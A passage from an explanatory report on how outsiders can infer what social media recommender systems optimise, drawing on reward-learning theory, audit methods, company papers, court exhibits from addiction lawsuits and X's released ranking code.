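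The outsider also doesn't know whether the formula has only two terms. With w = 2, Y would score 0.16 and X 0.14, but a bonus of just over 0.02 for X would reverse the order. The platform might give X that bonus because someone paid for the placement or because X comes from a new creator. It might also value what it would learn from the user's reaction. If it valued each bit of information at 0.2 likes, X would need to yield only slightly more than 0.1 bits of extra information. So even the conclusion that w is below 4/3 depends on an assumption about the rest of the formula, and real formulas can have hundreds of terms.

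### Rewards that leave no trace

Collecting more recommendations doesn't always help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward remain invisible even to an observer with unlimited data. One of them, potential shaping, matters directly for the question of learning about users. It assigns a number Φ to every state the agent can be in and adds

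γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. Here γ is the discount factor, the value now of one unit of reward in the next step.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extended this result to states that include everything the agent has learned, so Φ can measure how much a recommender has learned about a user. Suppose γ = 0.99 and one showing raises Φ from 0 to 1. The system receives a bonus of 0.99 in that slot. Φ is then 1 before and after every later slot, so the added term is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 in each. Discounted to the slot of the showing, these penalties add up to 0.99 and cancel the bonus. The system therefore ends up with the same total whether it learns about the user now, later or never.

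A scoring formula can thus contain an explicit reward for information and still have the same optimal recommendations as a formula without one. Developers add such terms because real systems are not optimal and the terms help them learn faster. The reward cancels out only if the series of slots never ends or the formula subtracts a final amount when the user leaves. If the formula adds a bonus for each bit and never subtracts it later, as with the λ term in the previous section, the bonus can change what the system shows. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, likewise notes that an uncorrected bonus for novelty can outweigh the actual task.

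Lidayan and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A program with a shaped bonus for the number of different levers tried so far experimented more than one without a bonus, then settled on the rewarding lever. A program with a bonus for variety among its last ten pulls kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others. A system's behaviour after it has found the best option therefore reveals more about its objective than the way it searches. In a feed, though, people's tastes change and new items keep arriving, so the system never quite finishes searching.

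Inferring an objective from recommendations also requires an assumption about how well the system pursues it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no guarantee of inferring the right reward if that assumption is wrong in any way. This error is easy to make with recommenders, because standard methods such as Thompson sampling don't plan perfectly and experiment even in a user's last slot.

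Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that an observer can recover an agent's reward, up to a constant, after seeing the agent act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The result assumes that the agent's choices are random in a known way, which won't be exactly true of a real feed. Auditors can't make a platform change its discount factor, but they can vary the conditions under which they observe the feed.

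### Predictions of five hypotheses

The table compares five pure cases, although a real platform may well combine several. "Trials" are exploratory recommendations.

| Hypothesis | As the account ages | Items that can't improve later recommendations | Profiling switched off | Two items with equal expected engagement now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, without exploration | No trials at any age | Only by mistake | Generally popular items, no trials | Arbitrary order |
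| Engagement with instrumental learning | Many trials at first, then fewer | Only by mistake | Trials of the user's tastes stop; trials of new items continue | More informative item first, if it raises later engagement |
| Learning as a separate objective | Trials decline, but continue after they stop paying off in engagement | Yes, if they reveal something about the user | Trials may continue if the platform still records reactions | More informative item first, even without later benefit |
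| Advertising revenue | Trials concentrate on topics that advertisers pay for | Yes, if the answer helps to sell advertising | Advertisements follow the topic on screen | Item that brings in more advertising money first |
| The platform's own or chosen items | Favoured items keep their advantage | Yes, if they are favoured | Advantage remains | Favoured item first |

Ageing is the easiest of these to observe. An auditor can create automated test accounts, script them to show constant tastes, and count the unfamiliar topics they receive each week. A steep decline fits instrumental learning, but a system without exploration would also produce one, because it has little data on a new account and many of its early recommendations don't match the account's tastes. If the share of unfamiliar topics stays high, the cause could be learning as a separate objective, rules that mix topics for variety,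 or ordinary exploration by a system whose designers expect tastes to change.

If a system keeps showing a user items when the reactions can't improve later recommendations, that would be better evidence that learning is a separate objective. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information so that any amount of it is worth nothing if it can't help the agent get more reward. Suppose a test account watches every cooking video to the end and skips nearly everything else. Its preference between two topics it almost never watches will hardly affect what the system should show it next. If the feed keeps comparing such topics, the prospect of more engagement from this account can't easily explain it. Engagement from other accounts might, since the test account's reactions also provide information about the videos. The auditor would have to use videos the platform already has plenty of data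 on, and even then the account's preference might be useful for advertising.

Switching off profiling removes the platform's model of the user from the ranking. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to offer this option. If the platform's own shows keep their places in the unprofiled feed, that could reflect either favouritism or broad popularity. A fall in engagement is weak evidence about the objective, because the user loses personalisation whatever purpose it served. Auditors also learn little about data collection from the switch, since a platform can stop using a profile for ranking and still record the user's reactions.

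Comparing items that are equally likely to engage the user reveals the most about the objective. If an auditor matches 100 of the platform's own items with 100 equally engaging items from outsiders, the platform's item might rank first in 62 of the pairs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recommend treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and rejects it if the data would be too improbable under it. Here the presumption is that chance decided the order of each pair independently, in which case a result of 62 or more would occur in about one audit in a hundred. That is a good reason to reject chance, but it doesn't establish favouritism, because the auditor may have matched the items on likes and replies while the platform also predicts watch time or return visits. Outcome tests, which compare how the last items admitted from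 two groups perform once shown, avoid some of this problem. If the auditor instead compares more informative items with less informative ones, the most obvious alternative explanation is a preference for fresh content, because the items the system knows least about are usually new.

Each result has more than one explanation, but fewer explanations fit several results together. Suppose a platform ranks its own videos first on new and old accounts, with and without profiling, and people watch them less than the videos ranked just below. Neither the videos' popularity nor what the system has learned about the user is then a very convincing explanation for the ranking.

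### Turning a hypothesis into a metric

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) offers a systematic way to design such tests. It describes recommendation as a loop in which the system shows an item, the user reacts, the reaction joins the records of all users, and the next recommendation depends on those records. To define a causal metric, an auditor specifies what to change in the loop (the intervention), what to observe afterwards (the outcome) and how to turn the observation into a number.

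Sharma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of metric:

- Associational metrics describe the system as it runs, for example by the variety of its recommendations.
- Interventional metrics measure the effect of a change, for example what happens when someone who used to watch cat videos starts liking dog videos.
- Counterfactual metrics concern a past that didn't happen, such as what this person would see today if they had reacted badly to cat videos last month.

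Auditors can learn a lot from associations alone. Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2019), in *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems*, collected the recommendations on film pages at IMDb, Google Play and Netflix's DVD service without logging in, and simulated people who click from film to film. On Google Play, films in seven genres, including comedy and horror, almost always led to more films of the same genre. IMDb's recommendations were more mixed. These findings show what visitors encounter, but they don't point to a particular objective. Google Play's narrower recommendations could come from a wish to hold people's attention, from a simple similarity rule or from a smaller stock, as the study found 2,143 films there and 172,582 on IMDb.

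For causal metrics, an auditor can intervene on the recommendations, on other users' data or on the user's own reactions. Outsiders with test accounts control how those accounts react. They can also imitate other users on a small scale, but they normally can't change the ranking that real people get.

The objective is part of the rule that turns records into recommendations, and is never itself the outcome in this framework. The auditor must therefore first work out what difference in recommendations a hypothesis about the objective predicts. To look for exploration, an auditor could set up two groups of test accounts that behave identically except towards gardening videos. Both groups have liked half the gardening videos they have seen, but accounts in one group have seen fifty and accounts in the other have seen two. The outcome is whether the next video is about gardening, and the metric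 is the difference in probability between the groups. A higher probability for the accounts that have seen only two would suggest exploration.

Such a test has two weaknesses. First, after only two reactions the platform will rely heavily on what similar users liked, so it may predict different like rates for the two groups. Second, detecting small differences takes a lot of data. If the probability were 2% in one group and 3% in the other, the auditor would need roughly 3,800 independent slots per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% error rate. Even a clear result would not show whether the learning serves another objective or is a separate one.

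Sharma and colleagues use their framework to measure how much control users have. Reachability is how much a user can raise the chance of seeing a certain item by changing their own ratings. Instability is how much another user's ratings can change what this user sees. An auditor with white-box access, who can see the system's inner workings, can calculate directly which rating changes have the most effect. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, so they have to change the ratings slightly, query the system again and estimate the effect from the difference.

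In tests on a public set of about a million film ratings, the black-box method found smaller gains in reachability than the white-box method, but matched it on stability. So for some questions, an auditor can learn nearly as much without access to the model's internals. However, both methods assume that the auditor can change ratings and see what the system then recommends. Outsiders cannot rewrite a real user's history on a commercial platform and rerun the recommender, so they cannot compute most counterfactual metrics.

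### Questions that need more than the feed

Test accounts can't answer questions about people's reactions. To find out whether a trial raises later engagement, someone has to assign real users to different recommendations at random. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how rarely independent researchers can do this on the big platforms, and proposes open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can run their own recommenders. Experiments there would give good evidence about the effects of a ranking, but not about what TikTok's ranking is for.

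Even the platforms can't get the answers directly from their logs. According to *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Chen, 2026), views and clicks at Netflix reflect the quality of a title together with the behaviour of the model, the way the page presents the title and the size of its audience. Netflix therefore estimates what the recommender would have done, and how people would have responded, without a given title or model decision.

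Other questions require the platform's internal predictions, such as what w is in the two-post example or whether two items have equal expected engagement. With those predictions, an auditor could also work out the weight the system puts on information, if it has one, but would need an experiment as well to estimate how much that information adds to later engagement.

Auditors can learn a company's purpose and its reasons for launching a change mostly from documents. Cen and Alur, who want auditors to have at least black-box access, concede that such access can't reveal developers' intentions. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue for access to inner workings and to "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation and internal evaluation results. Internal records might show, for instance, whether engineers added a bonus for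 information because it predicts return visits or because the advertising department asked for it.

Feeds still provide evidence that insiders may lack. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that company teams have the deepest technical access, but external researchers and users often encounter behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

### Whether a regulator needs to know the goal

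Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about a goal is harmless if every goal that fits the data leads to the same result for the purpose at hand. For example, a regulator enforcing a limit on violent videos in children's feeds doesn't need to know the platform's goal, because showing too many breaks the limit whether the platform does it to increase engagement, to collect data or by accident.

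An audit can work without any theory of the platform's objective. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed a compliance test that needs only black-box access and works whatever the platform is trying to maximise. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) adapts the test to compare a platform's feed with a baseline feed. The auditor gives both algorithms the same inputs and compares the results statistically, and the platform fails if the difference exceeds a threshold for any input. The hard decisions are political, such as who chooses the baseline and how large a difference to allow.

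A regulator who cares about effects would need to know more than the formula. Around 2017, according to Cen and Alur, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook knew the formula, but its own data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Cen and Alur draw a somewhat different lesson, that an earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify the weights.

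Effects can also mislead, because they depend on how others respond to a ranking. Franck and Peitz warn that the estimated effect on welfare may change sign once sellers can adjust. Suppose one hotel is worth €160 to a guest and costs €120, and another is worth €150 and costs €115. A site that ranks by value minus price puts the first hotel on top, and the guest gains €40. If the site triples the weight on price, the second hotel leads and the guest gains €35, so the change looks harmful. But the first hotel can regain the top spot by cutting its price to €118, and the guest then gains €42.

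A regulator needs to know more about a platform's goal when the law makes intent matter, and Cen and Alur note that much of US law does. The goal also matters for predicting what a platform will do in new conditions. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions can fit the same behaviour in one environment and differ as much as their measure allows in another, even if the environments are nearly alike. For example, two platforms with identical feeds could respond differently if a regulator banned one way of collecting data about users. A platform that learns about users only to increase engagement may have little reason to look for a replacement once its recommendations are good enough, while one that values the data apart from its effect on engagement would have more reason to.

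In such cases, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a platform explores only to improve engagement, the auditor has to disprove this, largely with evidence that the platform holds. A legislator could reverse the presumption for unusual trials, so that the platform would have to show from its own experiments that these trials improve engagement.

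## What companies' papers, internal documents and court records say

Documents can show what no test account could, such as why a company made a change or which metric managers wanted to raise. The large platforms have published engineering papers about their recommenders, employees have leaked internal explanations of how ranking works, and US lawsuits over addictive design have made public emails and presentations going back to 2015. Most of this material concerns engagement. Learning about users comes up fairly often, but always as a means to another goal.

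### YouTube's move from watch time to satisfaction

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how deep learning improved YouTube's recommender. In a passage quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), the engineers called their ranking objective "generally a simple function of expected watch time" and said they constantly tuned it with A/B tests. Both the training target and the scoring formula were therefore based on viewing time. YouTube had also set itself a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, the newspaper Dawn reported from a trial in 2026.

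YouTube replaced clicks with watch time in about 2012. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, distinguish two explanations for the change. The user-quality account is that watch time was a better sign than clicks that viewers had found something worthwhile. The revenue account is that longer sessions leave room for more advertisements. Gamba and colleagues think both could be true, and the formula would look the same either way.

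The published objective had become more complicated by 2019, when *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) described a system with several competing ranking objectives. The paper doesn't define the exact function that combines them. The data scientist Elfrink (2019), in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, summarised the objectives as engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because likes and clicks are both measured reactions.

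According to Fortune (2019), a YouTube spokeswoman said the company changed its recommender to reward viewer satisfaction in 2016, the year of the watch-time paper. She said it measured satisfaction through viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube still measured time after this change. Fortune reported two new internal metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time", which influenced much more than recommendations.

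The most informative of the YouTube papers is more recent. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a small neural network that replaced YouTube's hand-designed scoring formula, first on the page where people watch videos and later on the home page and in Shorts. For each video it estimates how much long-term satisfaction a click would add, compared with the viewer abandoning the list. It then ranks videos by

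score = click / (click + leave) × added satisfaction.

Here "click" is the probability that a viewer who reaches the video clicks on it, and "leave" is the probability that they give up on the list at that point. In an invented example, one video has a 20% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the viewer away and 3 units of satisfaction per click, which gives it a score of 2.0. A second video has a 30% chance of a click, a 30% chance of driving the viewer away and 3.5 units of satisfaction per click, which gives it a score of 1.75. The second video is better on clicks and on satisfaction per click, but it ranks lower because viewers are more likely to leave when they reach it.

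YouTube launched the first version after an A/B test in which its measure of long-term satisfaction rose by 0.21%. Adding the step that accounts for people leaving raised it by another 0.66%. When engineers removed the comparison with abandoning the list in a further test, satisfaction from the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the platform-wide measure fell by 0.46%. Someone who abandons one list may return through the home page or search, and a system that ignores this can overstate the list's value by counting satisfaction the viewer would have found anyway.

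The paper's scoring formula, training target and launch metric all refer to satisfaction. The paper also mentions secondary objectives that the system must keep above certain levels, but doesn't name them. They could include revenue or many other things.

The system learns about users through random trials, in which it moves a randomly chosen candidate video to the top of the list with a small probability. Wu and colleagues use the reactions to these videos to check and adjust the model, because the ranking itself biases reactions to normally ranked videos. This learning is instrumental, since the information serves the satisfaction measure.

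These trials make auditing harder. The published algorithm doesn't lower the probability of a trial as it collects more data on a viewer, so a test account could receive out-of-place videos for years even if YouTube doesn't value the information for its own sake. An auditor might also miss the trials altogether. The candidate videos have already passed retrieval, so many will suit the viewer, and the models learn from a small share of traffic, for example 1%. It is unclear from the paper whether the rest of the traffic includes random videos.

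YouTube's vice president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, testified in February 2026 that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" when a lawyer confronted him with the billion-hour goal. He also told the jury that the recommendation algorithm doesn't encourage endless scrolling (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial*). The 2024 paper partly supports him, since time is not the stated reward. But the reward is satisfaction added up over the videos watched, so it still increases when a satisfied viewer watches another video.

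Satisfaction with a video also differs from wellbeing. Internal YouTube slides from 2021, with editors' comments, include the lines "How are we measuring wellbeing? Current answer – we're not?" The slides are among the exhibits that the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, selected for *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026).

### Facebook's weights and Meta's exhibits

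In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal documents that listed the company's weights for "meaningful social interactions". The documents are unusually good evidence about a scoring formula because they include actual numbers. Some of the numbers were already out of date, since Facebook had cut the weight of a reshare the year before.

The company said it wanted to encourage exchanges between friends and relatives, and the extra weight for people close to the user fits that aim. Critics objected that posts often attract comments by making people angry. The formula rewards a comment whatever prompted it, so it can't be used to settle this dispute. The published reconstruction has no separate term for learning about users, but it isn't a complete list of what was in the formula.

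In 2024, Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese company Kuaishou still used hand-designed formulas to combine their predictions, according to Wu and colleagues. Meta has since added the survey-based model for Reels. Wu and colleagues also cite a Kuaishou paper on training a recommender to improve user retention.

The court exhibits describe goals that Meta's managers set for the company. In a 2015 email, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted time spent to rise by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). A 2016 email gives Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*.

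In a deposition for a New Mexico case, quoted by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said Meta had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. The Tech Oversight Project argues that the 2015 email contradicts his 2024 testimony to Congress that Meta did not set goals to maximise time. That depends on whether he was describing the company's past or its practice at the time.

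A later exhibit, from 2022, lists "milestones" for Instagram that would raise average daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg told the court that these were not targets, the broadcaster KQ2 reported: "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." A forecast can become an objective if managers are judged by whether they meet it. To check whether that happened at Instagram, outsiders would need to know how the company treated teams that fell short, and what those teams changed in the ranking to catch up.

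The exhibits also contain the clearest documentary example of a platform trying to learn about its users, described in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief filed by school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Facebook wanted to know which school each teenager attended. Only 9.3 million of 18.7 million active teenagers had named one, and a Meta employee testified that many of those had entered Hogwarts, a fictional school. In 2018 staff therefore planned a statistical model to estimate the probability that a teenager attended a given school. Other documents describe matching teenagers' locations during school hours to particular schools.

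Staff also explained why Facebook did all this. They wrote that getting more teenagers to fill in their high school "drives engagement" and daily use, because teenagers use an app more when their classmates do. Facebook also sent notifications to students at particular schools to make the app catch on there. It was learning about teenagers in order to increase engagement. But it was using profiles, locations and friendship patterns, and nothing in these passages suggests that it chose posts for the feed to see how a teenager would react.

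Another document quoted in the brief warns that "sophisticated reinforcement learning might increase the problem of tech addiction" in Facebook's feed and on Instagram. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar concern about training for long-term engagement. The quotation shows that someone at the company had considered the risk, but it is not evidence that the effect occurred.

Lawyers and campaigners choose the most damaging exhibits and sometimes claim more than the exhibits show. The Tech Oversight Project claims in the title of its release that teen addiction was the companies' "top priority". The exhibit that uses those words is an email saying Zuckerberg had decided that the top priority for the first half of 2017 "is teens". The brief also quotes a 2015 email about the need to "optimize for" teenagers sneaking a look at their phones during chemistry, in a sentence that ends with a smiley.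 The writer may have been joking about a real aim, but the sentence is poor evidence for a training target.

The courts have not decided what these documents prove about recommendation. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and YouTube for a young woman's depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Google said that the case rested on a misunderstanding of YouTube and that it would appeal, Good Morning America reported. In Oakland, a federal judge was due to decide the states' case against Meta, with only an advisory verdict from the jury. The parties ended that trial in August by settling claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

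### TikTok's leaked formula and Douyin's public one

In December 2021 the New York Times obtained a document called "TikTok Algo 101", which TikTok had written for its own employees. According to Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, it names four goals for the algorithm: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. The company's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users, and it had chosen to pursue this through retention and time spent, as Inverse reported from the same article. The document also contains a scoring formula, which Gizmodo reproduced:

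P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the symbols. P is presumably a predicted probability, E an expected amount and V the value TikTok put on each action, which would make the equation the same kind of weighted sum that Facebook used. The values are missing, and the document describes the equation as "highly simplified".

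The leak is valuable because it connects a company goal with a formula. It also gives an engagement reason for recommendations that look like exploration. Someone who sees only one kind of video will soon get bored and close the app, so TikTok might show a "forced recommendation" of something new, according to The Verge Today's *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021). TikTok would presumably learn from the person's reaction too, but the stated reason is to prevent boredom. An auditor who sees unfamiliar topics in a TikTok feed has to consider this reason before concluding that TikTok is showing them to collect data.

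Later disclosures mostly concern TikTok's business. According to an internal record quoted in the school districts' brief, an advertising-based business model "encourages optimization for time spent in the app". A review of 2021 includes an advertising revenue target and a figure for average daily use, but the numbers are blacked out in the public version of the brief. In a sales presentation, TikTok also told one brand that its algorithm makes the app "very addicting". The school districts treat this as an admission, but a company selling advertisements has an incentive to exaggerate how long people will stay on its app.

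Internal success metrics are rarer. *States probed TikTok for years* (OPB, 2024) reports that TikTok judged its default 60-minute daily time prompt for teenagers by whether it was "improving public trust". An outsider who knew only that the tool existed would probably have assumed it was meant to reduce use. A 2021 strategy paper on digital wellbeing, in the Tech Oversight Project's list, acknowledges that compulsive use is "rampant" and calls for better tools. It also says that the belief that TikTok is addictive is what most deters people from using it, so concern for users and concern for usage both favoured better tools.

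TikTok objects to how its critics use such material. When a court unsealed a video of employees worrying about the app's effects, a spokesperson called it "a shameful attempt to distort an open internal conversation" about safety, according to PetaPixel's *Newly Unsealed Videos Shows TikTok Staff Worrying* (2025). The objection has some force, because a company whose staff never discussed harm would have fewer damaging records but might well run a worse product. In the video, a member of the trust and safety team explains how searches for fitness or diets can lead to a feed full of disordered eating. This is evidence of what the system did and that staff knew about it, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted that result, since a formula that rewarded only watch time could also produce it.

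In March 2025 Han Shangyou, president of TikTok's Chinese sister app, Douyin, launched a website that explains the principles of its recommender, TechNode (2025) reported. The system estimates how likely someone is to take each action, gives each action a value and shows the video with the highest total, according to *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a summary by the Cognitive Technology Team. This matches the formula leaked from TikTok. Because one description was for staff and the other for the public, the match makes it more likely that both are broadly right. Douyin tracks likes, follows, shares and viewing time to predict preferences, as Feng reported in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*, so learning about users is again a means of choosing what to show them.

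The main audience for the website was probably the government. Chinese regulators were campaigning against "information bubbles", and *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) described changes that several platforms made in response. According to Sixth Tone, Kuaishou promised a way to opt out of algorithmic tracking and a "positive algorithm" that would favour trustworthy material. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered platforms to publish the rationale, objectives and mechanisms of their algorithms. Douyin and Kuaishou were in the first batch.

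As written, the Beijing order is broader than the DSA, which requires platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommenders. A platform can state that viewing time and follows affect a user's feed without giving their weights, and it need not mention the metric that decides launches. A company that has to publish its objectives must at least state a purpose, although it will naturally choose one that the regulator likes.

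### Learning about users in the record

The table sorts the main documents by the meaning of "objective" they bear on.

| Document | Date | Meaning of "objective" | Learning about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covington and Adams | 2016 | Training target, scoring formula | Means of predicting watch time |
| Kumthekar and colleagues | 2019 | Training targets, scoring formula in outline | Means of predicting reactions |
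| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | Training target, scoring formula, launch metric | Means, including random trials |
| Facebook's leaked weights | 2017–2020 | Scoring formula | Not mentioned |
| Meta's time-spent emails and milestones | 2015–2022 | Company's purpose | Not mentioned |
| Meta's plans to identify schools | 2018 | Company's purpose | Means of raising engagement |
| "TikTok Algo 101" | 2021 | Scoring formula, company's purpose | Means of predicting reactions |
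| Douyin's website | 2025 | Scoring formula in outline | Means of predicting reactions |

None of these documents shows a company valuing information about users beyond what it adds to engagement or satisfaction. The closest support for the critics' case comes from Oakland, where a lawyer for the states summed up Meta's business model as hooking users, holding them, harvesting their data and hiding the truth. The states were also suing under a federal law on children's data, but the exhibits that The Next Web describes from the opening days deal with time spent, retention and harm. Collecting children's data unlawfully would also differ from choosing posts in order to obtain it.

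A separate interest in data could exist without appearing in these sources. The lawyers in the addiction cases were looking for evidence about teenagers, compulsive use and harm, so a small bonus for uncertain items, deep in a ranking formula, would have been of little use to them. Engineers leave commercially sensitive terms out of their papers, as YouTube did with its secondary objectives, and the papers on ranking barely cover the advertising side of these companies.

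Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a platform gives separate weight to information about users. If it does, they think there is a 70% chance that the public record would show no sign of it, and if it doesn't, they expect no sign. Finding none should then lower their estimate from 20% to about 15%. The documents are much stronger evidence for the claims they support directly, such as that Meta and YouTube once set targets for time spent, or that Facebook inferred teenagers' schools to increase use.

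The most useful document would be a launch review of a change to exploration. It would record how much the trials reduced engagement at first, how much of that engagement later returned, and which result led managers to approve the change. If they accepted a lasting loss because advertisers or another product team wanted the data, the review would probably include that reason, since someone would have had to justify the loss.

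## What released source code shows

A platform's ranking formula has to be in its code or in a file that the code loads, so source code should be better evidence of the formula than the company's description. X, formerly Twitter, is the main test of how much outsiders can learn from released code. Twitter published a first repository in March 2023, and X last updated it substantially in September 2025. Elon Musk's AI company xAI published a second one, for a rewritten system, in January 2026 and has made large changes to it since.

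### The weights of 2023

Twitter's 2023 weights are now out of date, but they were the first that a major social media platform had published. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author engaged with 75, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. So one expected reply was worth as much as 27 expected likes.

Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that the formula wasn't in the code. Twitter changed the weights too often to keep them there, so it had to publish them in a separate file, which it had already revised once by the time Narayanan wrote. The formula gave a large negative weight to predicted negative feedback, such as "not interested", and apparently had no term for dwell time (how long someone pauses on a post). Narayanan welcomed both, since people often stare at trashy content they would never share.

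The code itself was less useful because Twitter kept back the trained models and the data, which contain private information, so nobody outside could run the system to find out why it recommended a particular tweet. Sol Messing, whose analysis New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics republished, saw no sign that the released parts were fake but called them "highly redacted". Messing also argued that ranking by engagement helps Twitter's business, because people who stay logged in see more advertisements and supply data for choosing better ones. No term in the published formula corresponds to this business reason.

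Many readers focused on a label called "author_is_republican", and Messing found metrics on Musk's account. Fortune (2023) reported that the code did not show how the company used such labels.

### Following the 2025 code upstream

Researchers have rarely audited platforms by reading their code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report that a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that inspected source code directly, and it did not examine a recommender system. In November 2026 they published an audit of the 2025 version of X's first repository, which has about 615,000 lines.

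They first listed the components that X's own statements describe as live or recently changed. They then started from the code that assembles the feed, followed its connections to each of these components, and used a reachability check to set aside any code that the feed never calls. They traced every signal in the remaining components back to its producer, or to the point where the trail left the repository. They recorded each of those points as a dead end, meaning something that live code depends on but the release doesn't contain. Finally, they sorted the components into four classes.

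| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | Removal of posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | Reduced scores for posts by strangers |
| Interface only | A call to an outside service or model | Labels from X's language model, Grok |
| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

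A reply ranked for someone who doesn't follow its author passes through most of these classes. The code drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old. Otherwise, a model called Navi, which runs outside the released code, predicts 15 reactions, and the system adds up the predictions using weights that are also missing from the release. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. With these default factors, which X may have changed, the reply keeps 56% of its original score.

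Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends. The most important for the objective is the set of 30 ranking weights, which all default to zero. Every post would score zero with these defaults, so X must load other values when the system runs, and those values can differ between experiment groups. The code limits some weights so that a predicted report can't raise a post's score and predicted dwell time can't lower it. But 22 of the weights can be anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000, so an outsider can't tell whether X rewards or penalises the behaviours they apply to. In the earlier example with the political quarrel, changing one weight put a different video on top.

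The list of predicted reactions doesn't show how the platform uses them. A platform may predict a reaction to reward it, penalise it or just monitor it.

The code also contains an option, off by default, to multiply each weight by one plus a random number seeded by user and day. X could use this to explore how different weights in the formula affect people's behaviour, rather than to explore people's tastes.

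Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to parameters that the 2025 release doesn't define, all in code left over from 2023 that the new feed no longer reaches. They include the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranker and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Without the reachability check, an auditor could have accused X of suppressing competitors in 2025 based on abandoned code. The check follows the connections in the release, but X may have deployed different ones.

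### Verified accounts and political labels

In March 2023, Twitter's code multiplied a tweet's score by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else if the author had paid for a blue checkmark. The July 2023 version also boosted tweets from creators who could sell subscriptions, by a factor of 1.1 or 1.3. These multipliers are direct evidence that the scoring formula had an objective besides engagement, because they applied regardless of which reactions the model predicted. But Narayanan warned that a doubled score could mean less or more than double the audience, depending on the user and the tweet.

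These multipliers are gone from the live part of the 2025 code. The checkmark is now one of the inputs to Navi, and its effect there is unknown. If paying authors tend to get more replies, for example, a model trained only to predict replies would learn to use the checkmark, even if nobody at X wanted to favour them. Including the checkmark as an input therefore doesn't alone establish a preference for paying accounts.

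Other code suggests more strongly that payment affects recommendations. The release still includes a 2023 recommendation service that puts paying authors first by default, and the push notification code still calls it. The ranking settings can also depend on whether the viewer pays. Bekavac and Mayer could not establish whether X uses either feature in production. The European Commission's 2025 fine covered the checkmark's deceptive design and other matters, but not ranking.

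When X switches on its Grok layer, the system attaches 13 annotations to each post, including whether it leans left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, the political label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this, as no filter, score or model input uses the label. But the system can count how many posts of each leaning it has served and log the counts with the viewer's user ID, though this logging is off by default.

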